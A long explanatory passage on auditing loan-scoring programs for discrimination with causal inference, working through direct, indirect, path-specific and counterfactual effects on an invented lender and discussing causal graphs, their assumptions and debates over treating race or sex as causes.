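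*A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2025) illustrates the same difference with a loan example. A classifier gives a 27-year-old man with an income of 65,000 a 60% chance of a loan. Changing "male" to "female" in his file doesn't show what would have happened if he had been a woman. Gender affects job opportunities, so his income would probably have been different too.

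Permitted inputs also have both kinds of effect. Changing only the income field from 45 to 55 adds 20 points to the applicant's score, but if the applicant earned 55, the score would rise by 24 points because the debt ratio would also fall.

### Direct and indirect effects

The controlled direct effect fixes the mediators at levels that the analyst chooses for everyone:

E[S(0, i, d) − S(1, i, d)]

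With income and debt ratio held fixed, the effect of group on the score is 5 points, whatever levels are chosen. The effect on the decision depends on those levels. With the cutoff at 520, an applicant with an income of 45 and a debt ratio of 40 is refused in either group. At an income of 50 and the same debt ratio, a member of group 0 scores 520 and gets the loan, while a member of group 1 scores 515 and doesn't.

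The natural direct effect instead leaves each applicant with the income and debt ratio that go with membership of group 1:

E[S(0, I(1), D(1))] − E[S(1)]

The epidemiologists Robins and Greenland introduced this quantity in 1992 as the "pure" direct effect, according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015). The name "natural" comes from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001). For someone who actually belongs to group 1, the file already contains I(1) and D(1), so the natural direct effect equals the input-only effect, which is again 5. The natural direct effect is therefore the easiest part of the total effect to establish for a lender's own program.

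The natural indirect effect keeps the group input at 1 and gives each applicant the income and debt ratio they would have had in group 0:

E[S(1, I(0), D(0))] − E[S(1)]

The applicant's score becomes 500 + 110 − 76 − 5 = 529, a gain of 24. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* notes that Robins and Greenland also defined an indirect effect in 1992. An analyst can't isolate such an effect by holding variables fixed, because that leaves the direct arrow in place, but a policy can sometimes remove the arrow. Pearl's example is a ban on asking job applicants their gender. If employers have no other way to tell an applicant's gender, any difference that remains in hiring is the indirect effect. Likewise, the blind version of the lender has no direct effect, and its indirect effect is 24, the difference between 510 and 534.

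Those 24 points come from two paths, and a path-specific effect measures one path at a time. For the path from group to income to score, the analyst changes income to 55 in the score equation but leaves the debt ratio at 40. The score is then 525, a gain of 20. For the path from group to income to debt ratio to score, the analyst leaves income at 45 in the score equation but changes the debt ratio to 38, the value it would have if income were 55. The score is then 509, a gain of 4.

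In each of these calculations, income has two values at once. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) uses the established term "recanting witness" for a variable like this, which carries the attribute's influence along both a path the analyst is measuring and one the analyst is excluding. Without stronger assumptions, the analyst can't estimate the separate effects from data. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) examines a graph with two mediators in sequence, like income and debt. An analyst can generally estimate the combined effect of the two paths through the first mediator from data, but not how that effect divides between them. The division into 20 and 4 is known here only because the invented lender's equations are given.

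Interventional effects avoid some of these difficulties by giving up on each applicant's own counterfactual income. Let G(a) be an income and debt ratio drawn at random from those that go with membership of group a. The interventional direct effect is

E[S(0, G(1))] − E[S(1, G(1))]

and the interventional indirect effect is

E[S(0, G(0))] − E[S(0, G(1))]

For the invented lender, these are again 5 and 24. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) recommends them for credit decisions because analysts can identify them under weaker assumptions than natural effects require. If the indirect influence has the same direction for everyone, they also give conservative bounds on the natural effects.

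The drawback of an interventional effect is that it may not describe anything that happens to anyone. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, shows that the indirect version can be nonzero even when no individual has an indirect effect. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) gives a counterexample that is easy to adapt to lending. Suppose a lender scores income only for salaried applicants, at two points per thousand, and membership of group 1 lowers income only for the self-employed, by 10 thousand. Half of each group is self-employed. Group membership then changes nobody's score through income. But an analyst who draws incomes from each whole group will assign salaried applicants incomes that average 5 thousand lower for group 1, and will report an indirect effect of 5 points,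 averaged over all applicants. Drawing incomes separately within each type of employment would solve the problem, if the data include employment type.

### Why effects on decisions may not add up

For the applicant's score, the direct gain of 5 and the indirect gain of 24 add up to 29. If a cutoff turns the score into a decision, the direct and indirect effects on that decision may not add up to the total effect.

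| Cutoff | Change the group input only (510) | Change income and debt only (529) | Change everything (534) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 508 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 520 | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| 532 | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |

At 532, neither the direct change nor the indirect change alone produces an approval, but the two together do. Both effects on the decision are therefore zero, while the total effect is one approval. At 508, either change alone produces an approval, so the two effects sum to two approvals even though the total effect is one. At 520, the two effects sum to the total effect because the direct change makes no difference.

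Pearl's general rule is that the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. At a cutoff of 532, the reverse change starts from a member of group 0 with 534 points. Giving this person the income and debt ratio of group 1 lowers the score to 510, so the person loses the loan, an effect of −1. Since the direct effect is 0, the total effect is 0 − (−1) = 1. In a linear model the reverse effect is equal and opposite to the forward one, so for scores the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

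Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) report a more extreme result from a simulation in *Fairness in Decision-Making*. Changing the attribute along the direct path alone lowered the probability of the outcome by about 80 percentage points, as did changing it along the indirect path alone. Changing both together moved the probability by less than one percentage point. An auditor who reports that some percentage of refusals is "due to" the direct path should therefore also report the total effect and the direction of the comparison.

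### Splitting an observed gap

Auditors often start from a gap between two groups' average scores or approval rates. Such a gap can include a spurious part, which comes from confounders and would remain even if membership had no effect on anybody. The split that Zhang and Bareinboim propose begins by asking what members of group 1 would score in group 0:

E[S | A=0] − E[S | A=1] = {E[S(0) | A=1] − E[S(1) | A=1]} + {E[S | A=0] − E[S(0) | A=1]}

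The first bracket is the total effect among members of group 1, which can be split into direct and indirect parts. The second bracket is the spurious part.

In the invented lender, nothing affects both group and score, so the spurious part of the gap is zero. Suppose instead that age is a confounder. Members of group 1 are five years younger on average, and each year of age adds 1 to income, so their average income is lower by a further 5. This lowers their average score by 10 points directly and by 2 through a higher debt ratio. The gap in average scores grows to 41 points, of which 5 are direct, 24 indirect and 12 spurious.

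The whole gap can be spurious. In an example from Zhang and Bareinboim, a company hires only applicants with more education, and education makes people less religious. Believers get fewer jobs, even though religion has no direct or indirect effect on hiring. In another of their simulations, with a threshold like a lender's cutoff, the gap was 35.2 percentage points. Based on their figures for removing each route, 23.1 points were spurious, 7.5 direct and 4.6 indirect. A rule against using the attribute would have left a gap of 27.7 points.

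Whether an effect counts as direct also depends on which mediators the dataset records. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) reports that women in a standard dataset were about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and that the direct effect accounted for about 16 of those points. In such data, the direct effect includes every influence that bypasses the recorded mediators, so it may include paths through unmeasured variables. A lender's program has no such paths, because it uses only the information in the applicant's file.

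Researchers disagree about whether to object to the spurious part. Zhang and Bareinboim call it a form of discrimination. According to *FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025), a later framework by Plečko and Bareinboim treats it as legally admissible. The age example suggests the answer depends on the confounder. A lender may have good reason to consider age, but would have less reason to consider a parent's ethnicity, which could also be a common cause of an applicant's group and income.

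### Counterfactual fairness

Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* that an average effect of zero can hide large gains for some people and large losses for others. An individual counterfactual concerns a single applicant and uses everything in that applicant's file as evidence.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this into a definition. A model with output Y is counterfactually fair if, for every applicant with attribute a and other characteristics x, every output y and every alternative value a′,

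P(Y(a) = y | X=x, A=a) = P(Y(a′) = y | X=x, A=a)

The applicant's output must have the same distribution in the actual world as in one where the attribute was different and everything it affects was free to change. The invented lender fails this test because the applicant scores 505 in one world and 534 in the other. The blind version also fails, with scores of 510 and 534.

Even specialists sometimes describe this definition as if it were the input-only effect. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) introduces it as altering race "while holding all the other attributes unchanged". The blind lender would pass under that wording, but the paper's formula lets the consequences of race change too.

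*PC-Fairness* (2019) gives a single formula that covers most of the effects in this section. Among people who share chosen facts, it compares the probability of an outcome when the attribute changes only along chosen paths with the probability when the attribute doesn't change. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) tabulates the special cases. Choosing all paths and no facts gives the total effect, while choosing all paths and everything in one applicant's file gives the quantity in Kusner's definition. An analyst can choose the facts to match the people the question concerns, but choosing the paths is more contentious because it means deciding which influences on a credit decision are acceptable.

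### Which paths are objectionable

The applicant's loan depends on this choice. If only the direct path is objectionable, the corrected score is 510 and the refusal stands. If the paths through income are also objectionable, the corrected score is 534 and the lender should have approved the loan. The dispute is about whether a lender may rely on an income that past discrimination has lowered.

Pearl uses an employment example to argue for counting only the direct path. He argues that lawsuits over hiring do not concern the effect of sex on applicants' qualifications, or of qualifications on hiring. He quotes a 1996 appeals court ruling that the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee's race been different "and everything else had been the same". The argument applies well to lending, because the lender did not set the applicant's wages, and the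 repayments must come out of the 45 that the applicant earns, not the 55 they would have earned in group 0.

*Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference* (2024) equates disparate treatment with a negative direct effect and disparate impact with a negative indirect effect. The first match is close. Since July 2026, Regulation B has mostly covered the direct path and intentional proxies. Disparate impact matches the indirect effect less closely, because a plaintiff who compares approval rates also counts the spurious part of the gap.

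Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, use loan rates to illustrate a weakness of counting only the direct path. Suppose that loan officers set rates by salary and race, and a lender trains a model on their decisions without the race column. If postcode is correlated with race, the model will give postcode a weight that the loan officers never gave it. Race then has no direct effect on the model's output, but part of the officers' racial penalty remains through postcode. Grabowicz and colleagues would remove the influence of race while keeping the influence of every other input as it was in the officers' decisions, so postcode would have a weight of zero.

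Kusner and colleagues defend counting every causal path. In one of their examples, a prejudiced employer turns down a qualified person, who is then more likely to default on a loan. Group membership therefore helps cause the default through a route the borrower could not control, and even a perfect forecast of default would pass the employer's prejudice on to the borrower. Kusner and colleagues would base decisions on things that group membership does not affect, including estimates of background factors such as qualifications.

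For the invented lender, this would mean scoring applicants on u1 and u2, which amounts to adding 29 points to the original score of everyone in group 1. An American lender that did so would risk a disparate-treatment claim from applicants in group 0. It would also be lending against income applicants do not have. If low income leads to default, some of the people the policy was meant to help would have debts they can't repay.

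In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) think that counting every path is too strict. They cite graduate admissions at Berkeley, where 45.5% of male applicants but only 30.4% of female applicants got in, because women applied more often to departments that admitted fewer people. They do not consider an effect through choice of department unfair. They define a decision as fair if it would have been the same had the attribute differed only along the unfair paths. Their method estimates what each mediator would have been without the unfair influence and leaves the rest of the person's information unchanged.

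They tried this on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, with sex as the protected attribute. They labelled the direct path and the path through bank accounts, savings and housing as unfair, but not the path through the amount and length of the loan. At the end of training, the model classified 76% of 300 test applicants correctly both with and without the correction. That is encouraging, but this was one small test set, and the accuracy doesn't show that they labelled the right paths.

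Someone also has to decide how to treat unlabelled paths. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) describe two approaches in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*. A sceptic objects to every path from the attribute to the decision unless it passes through a "resolving" variable, one that the attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. Someone with the "benevolent" viewpoint accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy. If income has no label, the sceptic objects to all 29 points. Labelling income as resolving makes 24 of them acceptable to the sceptic, including the 4 that pass through income and then debt.

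Kilbertus and colleagues require that setting a proxy to a different value leave the distribution of the output unchanged. This rule suits surnames better than income, because if income were labelled a proxy, the lender could not let it affect the score at all, even within one group.

The path-by-path approach has the strongest case of the three because it requires people to state which influences they accept and why. It corresponds to the legal defence of business necessity, which *PopResume* (2026) models for hiring by separating paths through job-related qualifications from paths that act as redlining. But Grabowicz and colleagues object that if any amount of influence may pass along a "fair" path, a decision-maker can discriminate through it. If the invented lender tripled the weight on income from 2 to 6, the path from group to income to score would lower the scores of group 1 members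 by 60 points instead of 20, and the whole reduction would still count as fair. A lender that relies on income should have to show that the weight it gives income is no larger than the evidence on repayment supports.

Even with such a limit, applicants in group 1 would be at a disadvantage that began with discrimination by someone other than the lender. Responsibility for offsetting that disadvantage could fall to lenders or to employers and governments, and the choice cannot be settled by estimating the 24 points.

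The table matches common questions to effects. Where it lists the program as a requirement, an auditor of human loan officers would instead need data on the officers' decisions.

| Question | Effect | Data needed | Invented lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the program itself use group membership? | Input-only | The program and the file | 5 points |
| What does membership cost, with all its consequences? | Total | Groups, scores and any confounders of the two | 29 |
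| Would membership matter at a given income and debt ratio? | Controlled direct | The program | 5 |
| What does membership cost apart from income and debt? | Natural direct | The program, and the income and debt ratio each applicant would have in group 1 | 5 |
| What does it cost through income and debt? | Natural indirect | The program, and each applicant's income and debt ratio under both memberships | 24 |
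| What if group 1 had group 0's spread of incomes and debts? | Interventional indirect | The program, each group's incomes and debts, and confounders | 24 |
| How much runs along each path? | Path-specific | Every mediator, plus structural equations where paths share a mediator and then divide | 5, 20 and 4 |
| Why do the groups' average scores differ? | Direct, indirect and spurious parts | Groups, scores, mediators and confounders | 5, 24 and 0; the last is 12 with the age difference |
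| Would this applicant have got the loan in the other group? | Individual counterfactual | Structural equations and the file | Yes, with 534 |

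## Drawing the causal graph and stating its assumptions

An auditor can compute the invented applicant's 5-point input-only effect from the program and the file alone. Computing the 29-point total effect, or the 24 points of it that pass through income, also requires a causal graph of how applicants come to have the incomes and debts in their files. The example of the invented lender included this graph, but a real auditor has to draw one. Two auditors with the same data can draw different graphs and therefore report different effects.

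### Building the graph

The auditor begins by listing every input to the program, the protected attribute (even if the program doesn't use it), the output, and any other variable that affects two or more of these, whether or not anyone recorded it. *Decomposing Discrimination*, which examines 89,465 mortgage applications in New York State, lists race, the lender's decision, four financial mediators (debt-to-income ratio, loan-to-value ratio, income and credit score) and earlier characteristics such as the purpose of the loan and the census tract. It also lists four variables missing from the data: wage discrimination by employers, neighbourhood disinvestment, inherited wealth and school quality.

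Next, the auditor puts the variables in the order in which their values were settled, because nothing can cause what came before it. For a typical loan the order might be:

| Stage | Usually recorded | Usually unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| By birth | Sex, race, year of birth | Parents' wealth, where they lived |
| Before applying | Education, job, income, debts, current address | School quality, health, discrimination by employers |
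| Application | Amount and duration requested | Why some people never applied |
| Lender's decision | Score, approval, terms offered | A loan officer's impressions |
| Afterwards | Repayment | Later job loss or illness |

Ordering the variables rules out most graphs. Ten variables can form about 4.2 × 10^18 graphs without loops, according to *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025). A complete order leaves 45 possible arrows, and so 2^45 (about 3.5 × 10^13) graphs. The invented lender's four variables can form 543 graphs, of which 64 fit the order group, income, debt ratio, score. The lender can identify the three arrows into the score from its own program, which leaves eight graphs.

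Ordering the variables by time can also expose mistakes. The New York data did not include credit scores, so the study inferred them from the interest rate for approved loans and from the stated reasons for denial for the rest. The lender set those rates and gave those reasons when it decided or afterwards, yet the study's graph treats the credit score as a cause of the decision. This is more serious than the ordinary measurement error the paper considers it to be, since some applicants have a low score in the data only because the lender refused them and cited their credit.

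The auditor then draws an arrow from one variable to a later one if changing the first would change the second while everything else on the list stayed the same. An auditor who isn't sure should draw the arrow, since leaving it out is the stronger claim. For example, the invented lender's graph has no arrow from group to debt ratio. For a real lender, that would mean, among other things, that card companies had never charged members of group 1 higher interest than other people with the same income.

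Last, the auditor marks the unmeasured causes, usually with dashed arrows. If parents' wealth is unmeasured and affects both income and debt, it gets a dashed arrow to each. The New York study also draws dashed arrows into the lender's decision, because factors such as a biased property appraisal could lead to a denial. An auditor of a program can leave out the dashed arrows into the decision once the graph includes all of the program's inputs.

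### What the assumptions mean for a loan file

To compute an effect from data, the auditor needs the graph and three further assumptions.

Consistency means that an applicant's recorded score is the score they would have if someone set the attribute to the value it already has. In symbols, S = S(a) for anyone whose group is a. Consistency fails when one value covers several situations. An applicant could raise income from 45 to 55 through a pay rise, a second job or a partner's wages. The program adds 20 points in each case if nothing else in the file changes, but each may affect the debt ratio differently. If so, "the effect of earning 55" has no single value. Consistency also fails if the lender replaced its model halfway through the period, since the same file could have two scores. Analysts usually also assume that one person's attributes don't affect another person's outcome. A lender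 that approves the best 1,000 applications each month violates this assumption, because each approval takes a place from somebody else.

The absence of unmeasured confounding means that, among applicants who are alike on the recorded earlier variables W, nothing else affects both the cause and the outcome. For the total effect of group, S(a) must be unrelated to A within each level of W. For effects that involve income and debt, the auditor must also rule out hidden common causes of the two. If parents' wealth raises applicants' incomes and keeps them out of debt, for example, the auditor will overestimate how far a pay rise reduces the debt ratio. If the estimate is 0.3 percentage points per thousand when the true value is 0.2, a rise of 10 thousand will seem to be worth 26 points instead of 24.

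Interventional effects have this requirement too, although they need weaker assumptions than natural effects in other respects. *Decomposing Discrimination* claims that they avoid part of it, so that inherited wealth could affect both people's finances and the lender's decision without biasing the results. The proof doesn't support this claim, because one step equates the denial rate applicants would have if they were given a certain debt ratio with the denial rate among applicants who actually have that ratio. Those rates differ if people with low debts also tend to have inherited money that influences the lender's decision.

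Overlap means that both groups appear among every kind of applicant the auditor compares, or 0 < P(A=1 | W) < 1. If all the applicants from one census tract belong to group 1, the data contain nobody from group 0 to compare them with, and a regression will extrapolate from other tracts. The New York sample has 82,721 white applicants and 6,744 Black applicants. On average, minorities make up 27.2% of residents in the white applicants' tracts and 57.7% in the Black applicants' tracts, so many tracts may offer few comparisons. An auditor of a program doesn't need overlap to measure the input-only effect, because the auditor can create the missing file and submit it.

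### Neighbourhood, loan terms and who applies

Neighbourhood is hard to place in the graph because it could be a common cause or a consequence. The New York study puts census tract before race and adjusts for tract. The paper acknowledges that tracts partly reflect historical racial sorting, and that reclassifying them as mediators would raise its estimate of the indirect effect.

In the example of the invented lender, group membership lowers income by 10 thousand. Suppose that 4 thousand of this arises because members of group 1 live where there are fewer jobs. Each thousand of income is worth 2.4 points, counting its effect on the debt ratio, so this route accounts for 9.6 points of the total effect. If neighbourhood is a consequence of group, the total effect is still 29 points. An auditor who treats neighbourhood as a common cause and adjusts for it will report a total effect of 19.4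 points, though the direct effect is 5 points either way.

Often the solution is to split the variable by date. Housing discrimination can affect where the applicant lives now, so the address on the application belongs after race in the graph. Where the parents lived before the applicant was born belongs before race. Loan files rarely include this earlier location, so an auditor who wants to adjust for it will have to use other data or mark it as unmeasured.

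It may be unclear whether the applicant or the lender chose the loan amount and duration. Most credit models treat them as facts about the applicant. *Fairness Beyond Binary Decisions* (Kanubala, Valera and Gupta, 2024) treats them as decisions by the lender, which may depend on sex both directly and through characteristics such as income, and which affect whether the borrower repays. It cites a microfinance study by Agier and Szafarz that found no significant difference between men's and women's approval rates but a substantial difference in the size of their loans, which an audit of approvals alone would have missed.

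Kanubala and her co-authors fitted linear equations to the German loan data that Chiappa and Gillam had used, and assumed no hidden confounders. They estimated that if the lender had treated women as it treated men, women's loans would have been 10% longer and 20% larger on average, and their odds of repaying 9% lower. The larger loans that men received thus made men look like worse risks. The predictions of a model trained on this repayment record would partly reflect the effects of the lender's terms rather than the borrowers themselves.

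It is harder to say whether the lender discriminated. About three quarters of the effect on loan size was direct, meaning that the recorded characteristics did not account for it. Kanubala and colleagues call this discrimination, which follows if the lender set the amounts. If women asked for less, the effect could reflect their preferences or their expectation that the bank would refuse a larger request. Chiappa and Gillam had labelled the path through these same two columns as fair. Recording the amount requested and the amount offered as separate variables, with an arrow from the first to the second, would settle the matter. The lender is responsible for any difference in what it offers men and women who make the same request and are otherwise alike.

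The data are also selected, because they cover only people who applied. Suppose that u1, the part of income that doesn't depend on group, is −15, −5, 5 or 15 with equal probability in both groups. Everybody in group 0 applies, but in group 1 the people with −15 expect a refusal and don't apply. Among applicants, u1 averages 0 in group 0 and 5 in group 1, so u1 and group membership are associated although neither affects the other and they have no common cause. This selection raises group 1's average income from 50 to 55, while group 0's stays at 60, and it narrows the gap in average scores from 29 points to 17. If group membership had no effect on income, the same pattern of applying would make group 1 look richer than group 0.

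Statisticians call a variable such as "applied" a collider, because two arrows meet at it. Restricting the data to one value of a collider creates an association between its causes. The auditor should therefore add "applied" to the graph, with arrows from everything that affects it, and do the same for later stages of selection. For example, the New York study kept only applications that ended in a loan or a denial. If a lender offered some Black applicants poor terms and they turned them down, those applicants are missing from the study's data.

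### Learning the graph from data

Causal discovery algorithms infer a causal graph from data. One family of these algorithms tests which variables become unrelated once others are held fixed. Suppose that education affects income, and income affects card spending. Education and spending will then be correlated overall but unrelated among people with the same income. The same pattern would appear if spending affected income and income affected education, or if income affected both of the others. These tests therefore cannot distinguish between the three graphs, which form an equivalence class, however much data is available. An auditor who knows that the applicants finished their education before they earned their current incomes can rule out the two graphs in which income affects education.

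Colliders are easier to detect. If education and health both affect income and are otherwise unrelated, they will be uncorrelated overall but correlated among people with the same income. An algorithm can use this pattern to infer that both arrows point to income.

Other algorithms use the shape of the data's distribution to determine the direction of arrows. DirectLiNGAM assumes that all relations are linear and that the unobserved influences do not follow a bell curve. If income affects debt, the part of debt that income does not predict is independent of income, but the part of income that debt does not predict still depends on debt. The algorithm uses this difference to determine the arrow's direction. If the influences follow a bell curve, the unpredicted part is independent in both cases, so the algorithm cannot determine the direction.

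Takahashi, Shimizu and Tanaka (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery*, measured how much this matters using data simulated from a known graph of eight variables. They used several algorithms to recover the graph and ranked the inputs by how much changing each would alter a model's prediction. When the noise in the variables was uniformly distributed, the ranking based on DirectLiNGAM's graph had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ranking, compared with 0.61 without a graph. When the noise was normally distributed, DirectLiNGAM's correlation fell to 0.33, below the 0.56 without a graph.

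They then applied the method to 14,018 business customers of Shiga Bank, a regional bank in Japan. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted whether the bank rated each business high or low. Its inputs were industry type, capital stock, number of employees, annual sales, and total liabilities and equity. Before running DirectLiNGAM, the researchers required industry to affect all four other inputs and every input to affect the rating directly, so the algorithm had to find only the arrows among those four inputs. It drew arrows from capital to sales, from capital to total liabilities and equity, and from that total to sales.

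Industry was the most important input, while employees and sales mattered less because changing them changed nothing else in the graph. Without the graph, capital was much less important, which the researchers thought contradicted what is known about business.

The study showed that the whole procedure can be run on a bank's data, but it is weak evidence that the graph was right. Nobody knows the true graph, so Takahashi and colleagues could only check whether the arrows were plausible. Industry probably ranked first partly because they had assumed that it affected everything else. They had also sorted each of the four numerical inputs into ten equal-sized bins, which changes the distribution shapes that DirectLiNGAM relies on.

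Valério and colleagues show how strongly such constraints can influence an audit. They simulated 1,000 people with a protected attribute and two other variables, and ran a discovery algorithm on 100 resampled versions of the data. They then estimated the share of a classifier's negative decisions that would become positive if the attribute changed. With no constraints, the average for a logistic regression was 20.5%, but the graphs differed so much that the estimates ranged from 0 to 60%. Requiring the attribute to come before the other two variables raised the average to 57.9% and narrowed the range to between 50% and 66.7%. Forbidding one arrow from the attribute instead gave an average of 0.4% and a range of 0 to 6.7%. These two constraints led to opposite conclusions, each with a fairly narrow range, so agreement among the graphs does not guarantee that they are right.

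Their algorithm also assumes that the data have no hidden common causes and no selection bias, and loan data usually have both. Discovery is therefore more useful for challenging a graph that people have drawn than for replacing it. If two variables are strongly dependent in the data but the auditor drew no arrow between them, the auditor needs to explain the dependence.

The Shiga graph has an arrow from capital to total liabilities and equity. Capital is part of that total, so a business with more capital has a larger total by addition, not by causation. Some philosophers and legal scholars think that drawing arrows from race and sex in causal graphs is the same mistake.

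### What it means to change race or sex

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, start from modularity, the requirement that each arrow in a causal graph stand for a separate mechanism that an analyst can alter without changing the others. They compare sex and race to Catholicism. Believing in papal infallibility and attending Sunday Mass, they argue, are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, rather than effects of being Catholic. If all Catholics gave them up, "Catholic" would mean something else. Similarly, they argue that many of the "effects" of sex in causal graphs, such as the subjects women study or the careers they aim for, are part of what it means socially to be a woman.

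If that is right, an auditor can't cleanly separate a direct effect of sex from its indirect effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give the example of a university that rejects people with attached earlobes. This would be irrational and perhaps cruel, but few would call it discrimination in the sense that applies to race. It would become discrimination in that sense if people with attached earlobes were also steered away from certain careers and treated as inferior elsewhere. The direct effect is therefore a serious wrong because of the social patterns that analysts label "indirect".

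Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, apply a similar objection to a loan. A lender refuses a mortgage to Nora, who earns $40,000. It is easy to understand the claim that she would have got it with an income of $60,000, but the claim that she would have got it had she not been Latina requires an account of what being Latina is and which other facts about her would stay the same. They consider three views of race. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a product of history and power, it is hard to see how to change it for one person and leave the rest of her life alone. Scientists have discredited the third view, that race is a biological trait. Like some other specialists, Kasirzadeh and Smart describe counterfactual fairness as keeping everything about a person the same except race. The actual definition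 lets the consequences of race change too, but an analyst who applies it must still say what those consequences are.

The choice of what to hold fixed can decide a legal dispute. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) discusses *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 US Supreme Court case about whether an employer's firing of a gay man was sex discrimination. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, who would have kept her job, while the dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, who would also have been fired.

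One reply to the objection, proposed by Greiner and Rubin (2011) in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, is to study perceptions of race or sex instead of the traits themselves. An experimenter can't randomly assign an applicant's race but can change what the decision-maker perceives by changing the name on an application. In a well-known study that Mossé and colleagues describe, otherwise identical CVs received 50% more invitations to interview when they carried white-sounding names.

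This approach also requires specifying when the cause occurs. Greiner's *Timing Is Everything* places it at the moment when the decision-maker first perceives the person's race, and takes everything earlier as given. Greiner accepts that this is sometimes wrong. For example, a university that spent less on women's sport because women showed less interest would be relying on preferences that earlier stereotypes had shaped, and we might not want to allow that. The method also requires an identifiable decision-maker. *Causation and Manipulation, V* gives a firm being sued for discrimination as a case that meets this requirement, and "the set of all employers in the United States" as one that doesn't.

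Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answered this reply in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), arguing that people often perceive race and other relevant features together, so their effects can't be separated. For example, a loan officer who sees a Black-sounding name may read the same job title or address differently. This is a serious problem for studies of loan officers, but it matters much less for a program, because an auditor can change one input field alone.

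A second reply treats the attribute as standing for its components. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, suggest studying the parts of race that can vary separately, such as a name or a neighbourhood. Mossé and colleagues develop the idea by comparing race to colour. If a bird pecks at anything red, we can say that it pecked at a particular object because the object was red or because it was crimson. "Red" summarises the shades, and painting the object blue necessarily changes its shade too. Similarly, changing someone's race means changing enough of the underlying facts that they would count as belonging to another group. Race and its components then belong in two graphs at different levels of detail, and modularity has to hold only within each graph.

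This answers the objection that race can't be a cause at all, but only if the different ways of changing race have roughly the same effect, which they may not. Replacing "Harvard" with "Howard", a historically Black university, could affect an employer differently from replacing "Greg" with "Jamal". If changing a surname lowered a loan applicant's score by 3 points and changing a postcode lowered it by 12, the "effect of race" would have no single value, and the auditor should report both figures.

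The input-only effect is compatible with all these positions. If the invented lender's program deducts 5 points when the group field contains a 1, that is a fact about the program, whatever group membership is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could accept the 5-point figure but deny that it isolates the influence of race, or that it could by itself explain why the deduction is wrong.

On the perception view, an auditor can also measure direct effects on the decisions of human loan officers. This view excludes the 24 points that pass through income, because the applicant had that income before the lender saw the file. On the component view, each component has its own effect, and a total effect exists to the extent that different ways of changing the group give the same result. If low income is part of what group membership consists of, the 24 points are not an effect of membership.

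Even then, the auditor can ask the related question of what would happen if a policy raised the income of everyone in group 1 by 10 thousand. The invented applicant would score 529 and get the loan. This question needs no theory of race because the intervention is on income, and people on every side of the debate can make sense of it.

An auditor who wants the full 29 points must say what the group node stands for. It could be the entry in the lender's records, how other people have treated the applicant since birth, or the family and place the applicant was born into. Under the last meaning, the parents' address changes with the group, so the auditor should not adjust for that address.

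## Changing the model's inputs and recording the output

The 5-point input-only effect is the easiest figure in an audit to obtain, because the auditor needs only permission to submit files and read the scores. The auditor changes only one entry in a real applicant's file, submits the original and changed versions, and subtracts one score from the other. The auditor repeats this for every file in a sample and averages the differences.

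In the invented lender, group membership has only two values, so the auditor switches it. Income has many values, and the auditor has to choose a replacement. One option is to add 10 thousand to everybody's income, which raises every score by 20 points. Sen, Mardziel and colleagues (2018), in *Supervising Feature Influence*, instead replace the entry with one drawn at random from the whole set of applicants and count how often the decision changes. If h(X) is the decision on a real file X, their measure of the influence of an input is

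P[h(X) ≠ h(X with that input replaced at random)]

This measure ignores direction, so approvals gained and approvals lost do not cancel out.

Switching the group entry changes every score by 5 points, but it changes the decision only for applicants near the cutoff of 520. These are members of group 1 who score at least 515 but less than 520, and members of group 0 who score at least 520 but less than 525. If 35 of 1,000 applicants fall in these two bands, group membership determines the outcome for 3.5% of them, all of whom would get the loan in group 0 and be turned down in group 1.

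### Why this is a true experiment

An auditor can run a credit-risk model on an applicant's file, change one entry, and run it again. If the model is fixed and always returns the same output for the same input, the changed entry must have caused any difference between the two outputs. Confounding can't occur because the auditor sets the value. Cook and Kazinnik (2025) point out in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* that this avoids a problem in most causal research, where nobody can observe the same person both with and without the cause.

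The experiment works only if nothing else changes between the two submissions, so the lender must not replace the model in that time. If the lender's software calculates the debt ratio from income before scoring, editing income on the application form changes two inputs at once, so the auditor has to edit the values that reach the model instead. If the model's output is partly random, as with many language models, the auditor has to run each version several times.

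The result describes only the program, so it leaves out the 24 points that the invented applicant loses through the effect of group membership on income.

### Correlated inputs and artificial files

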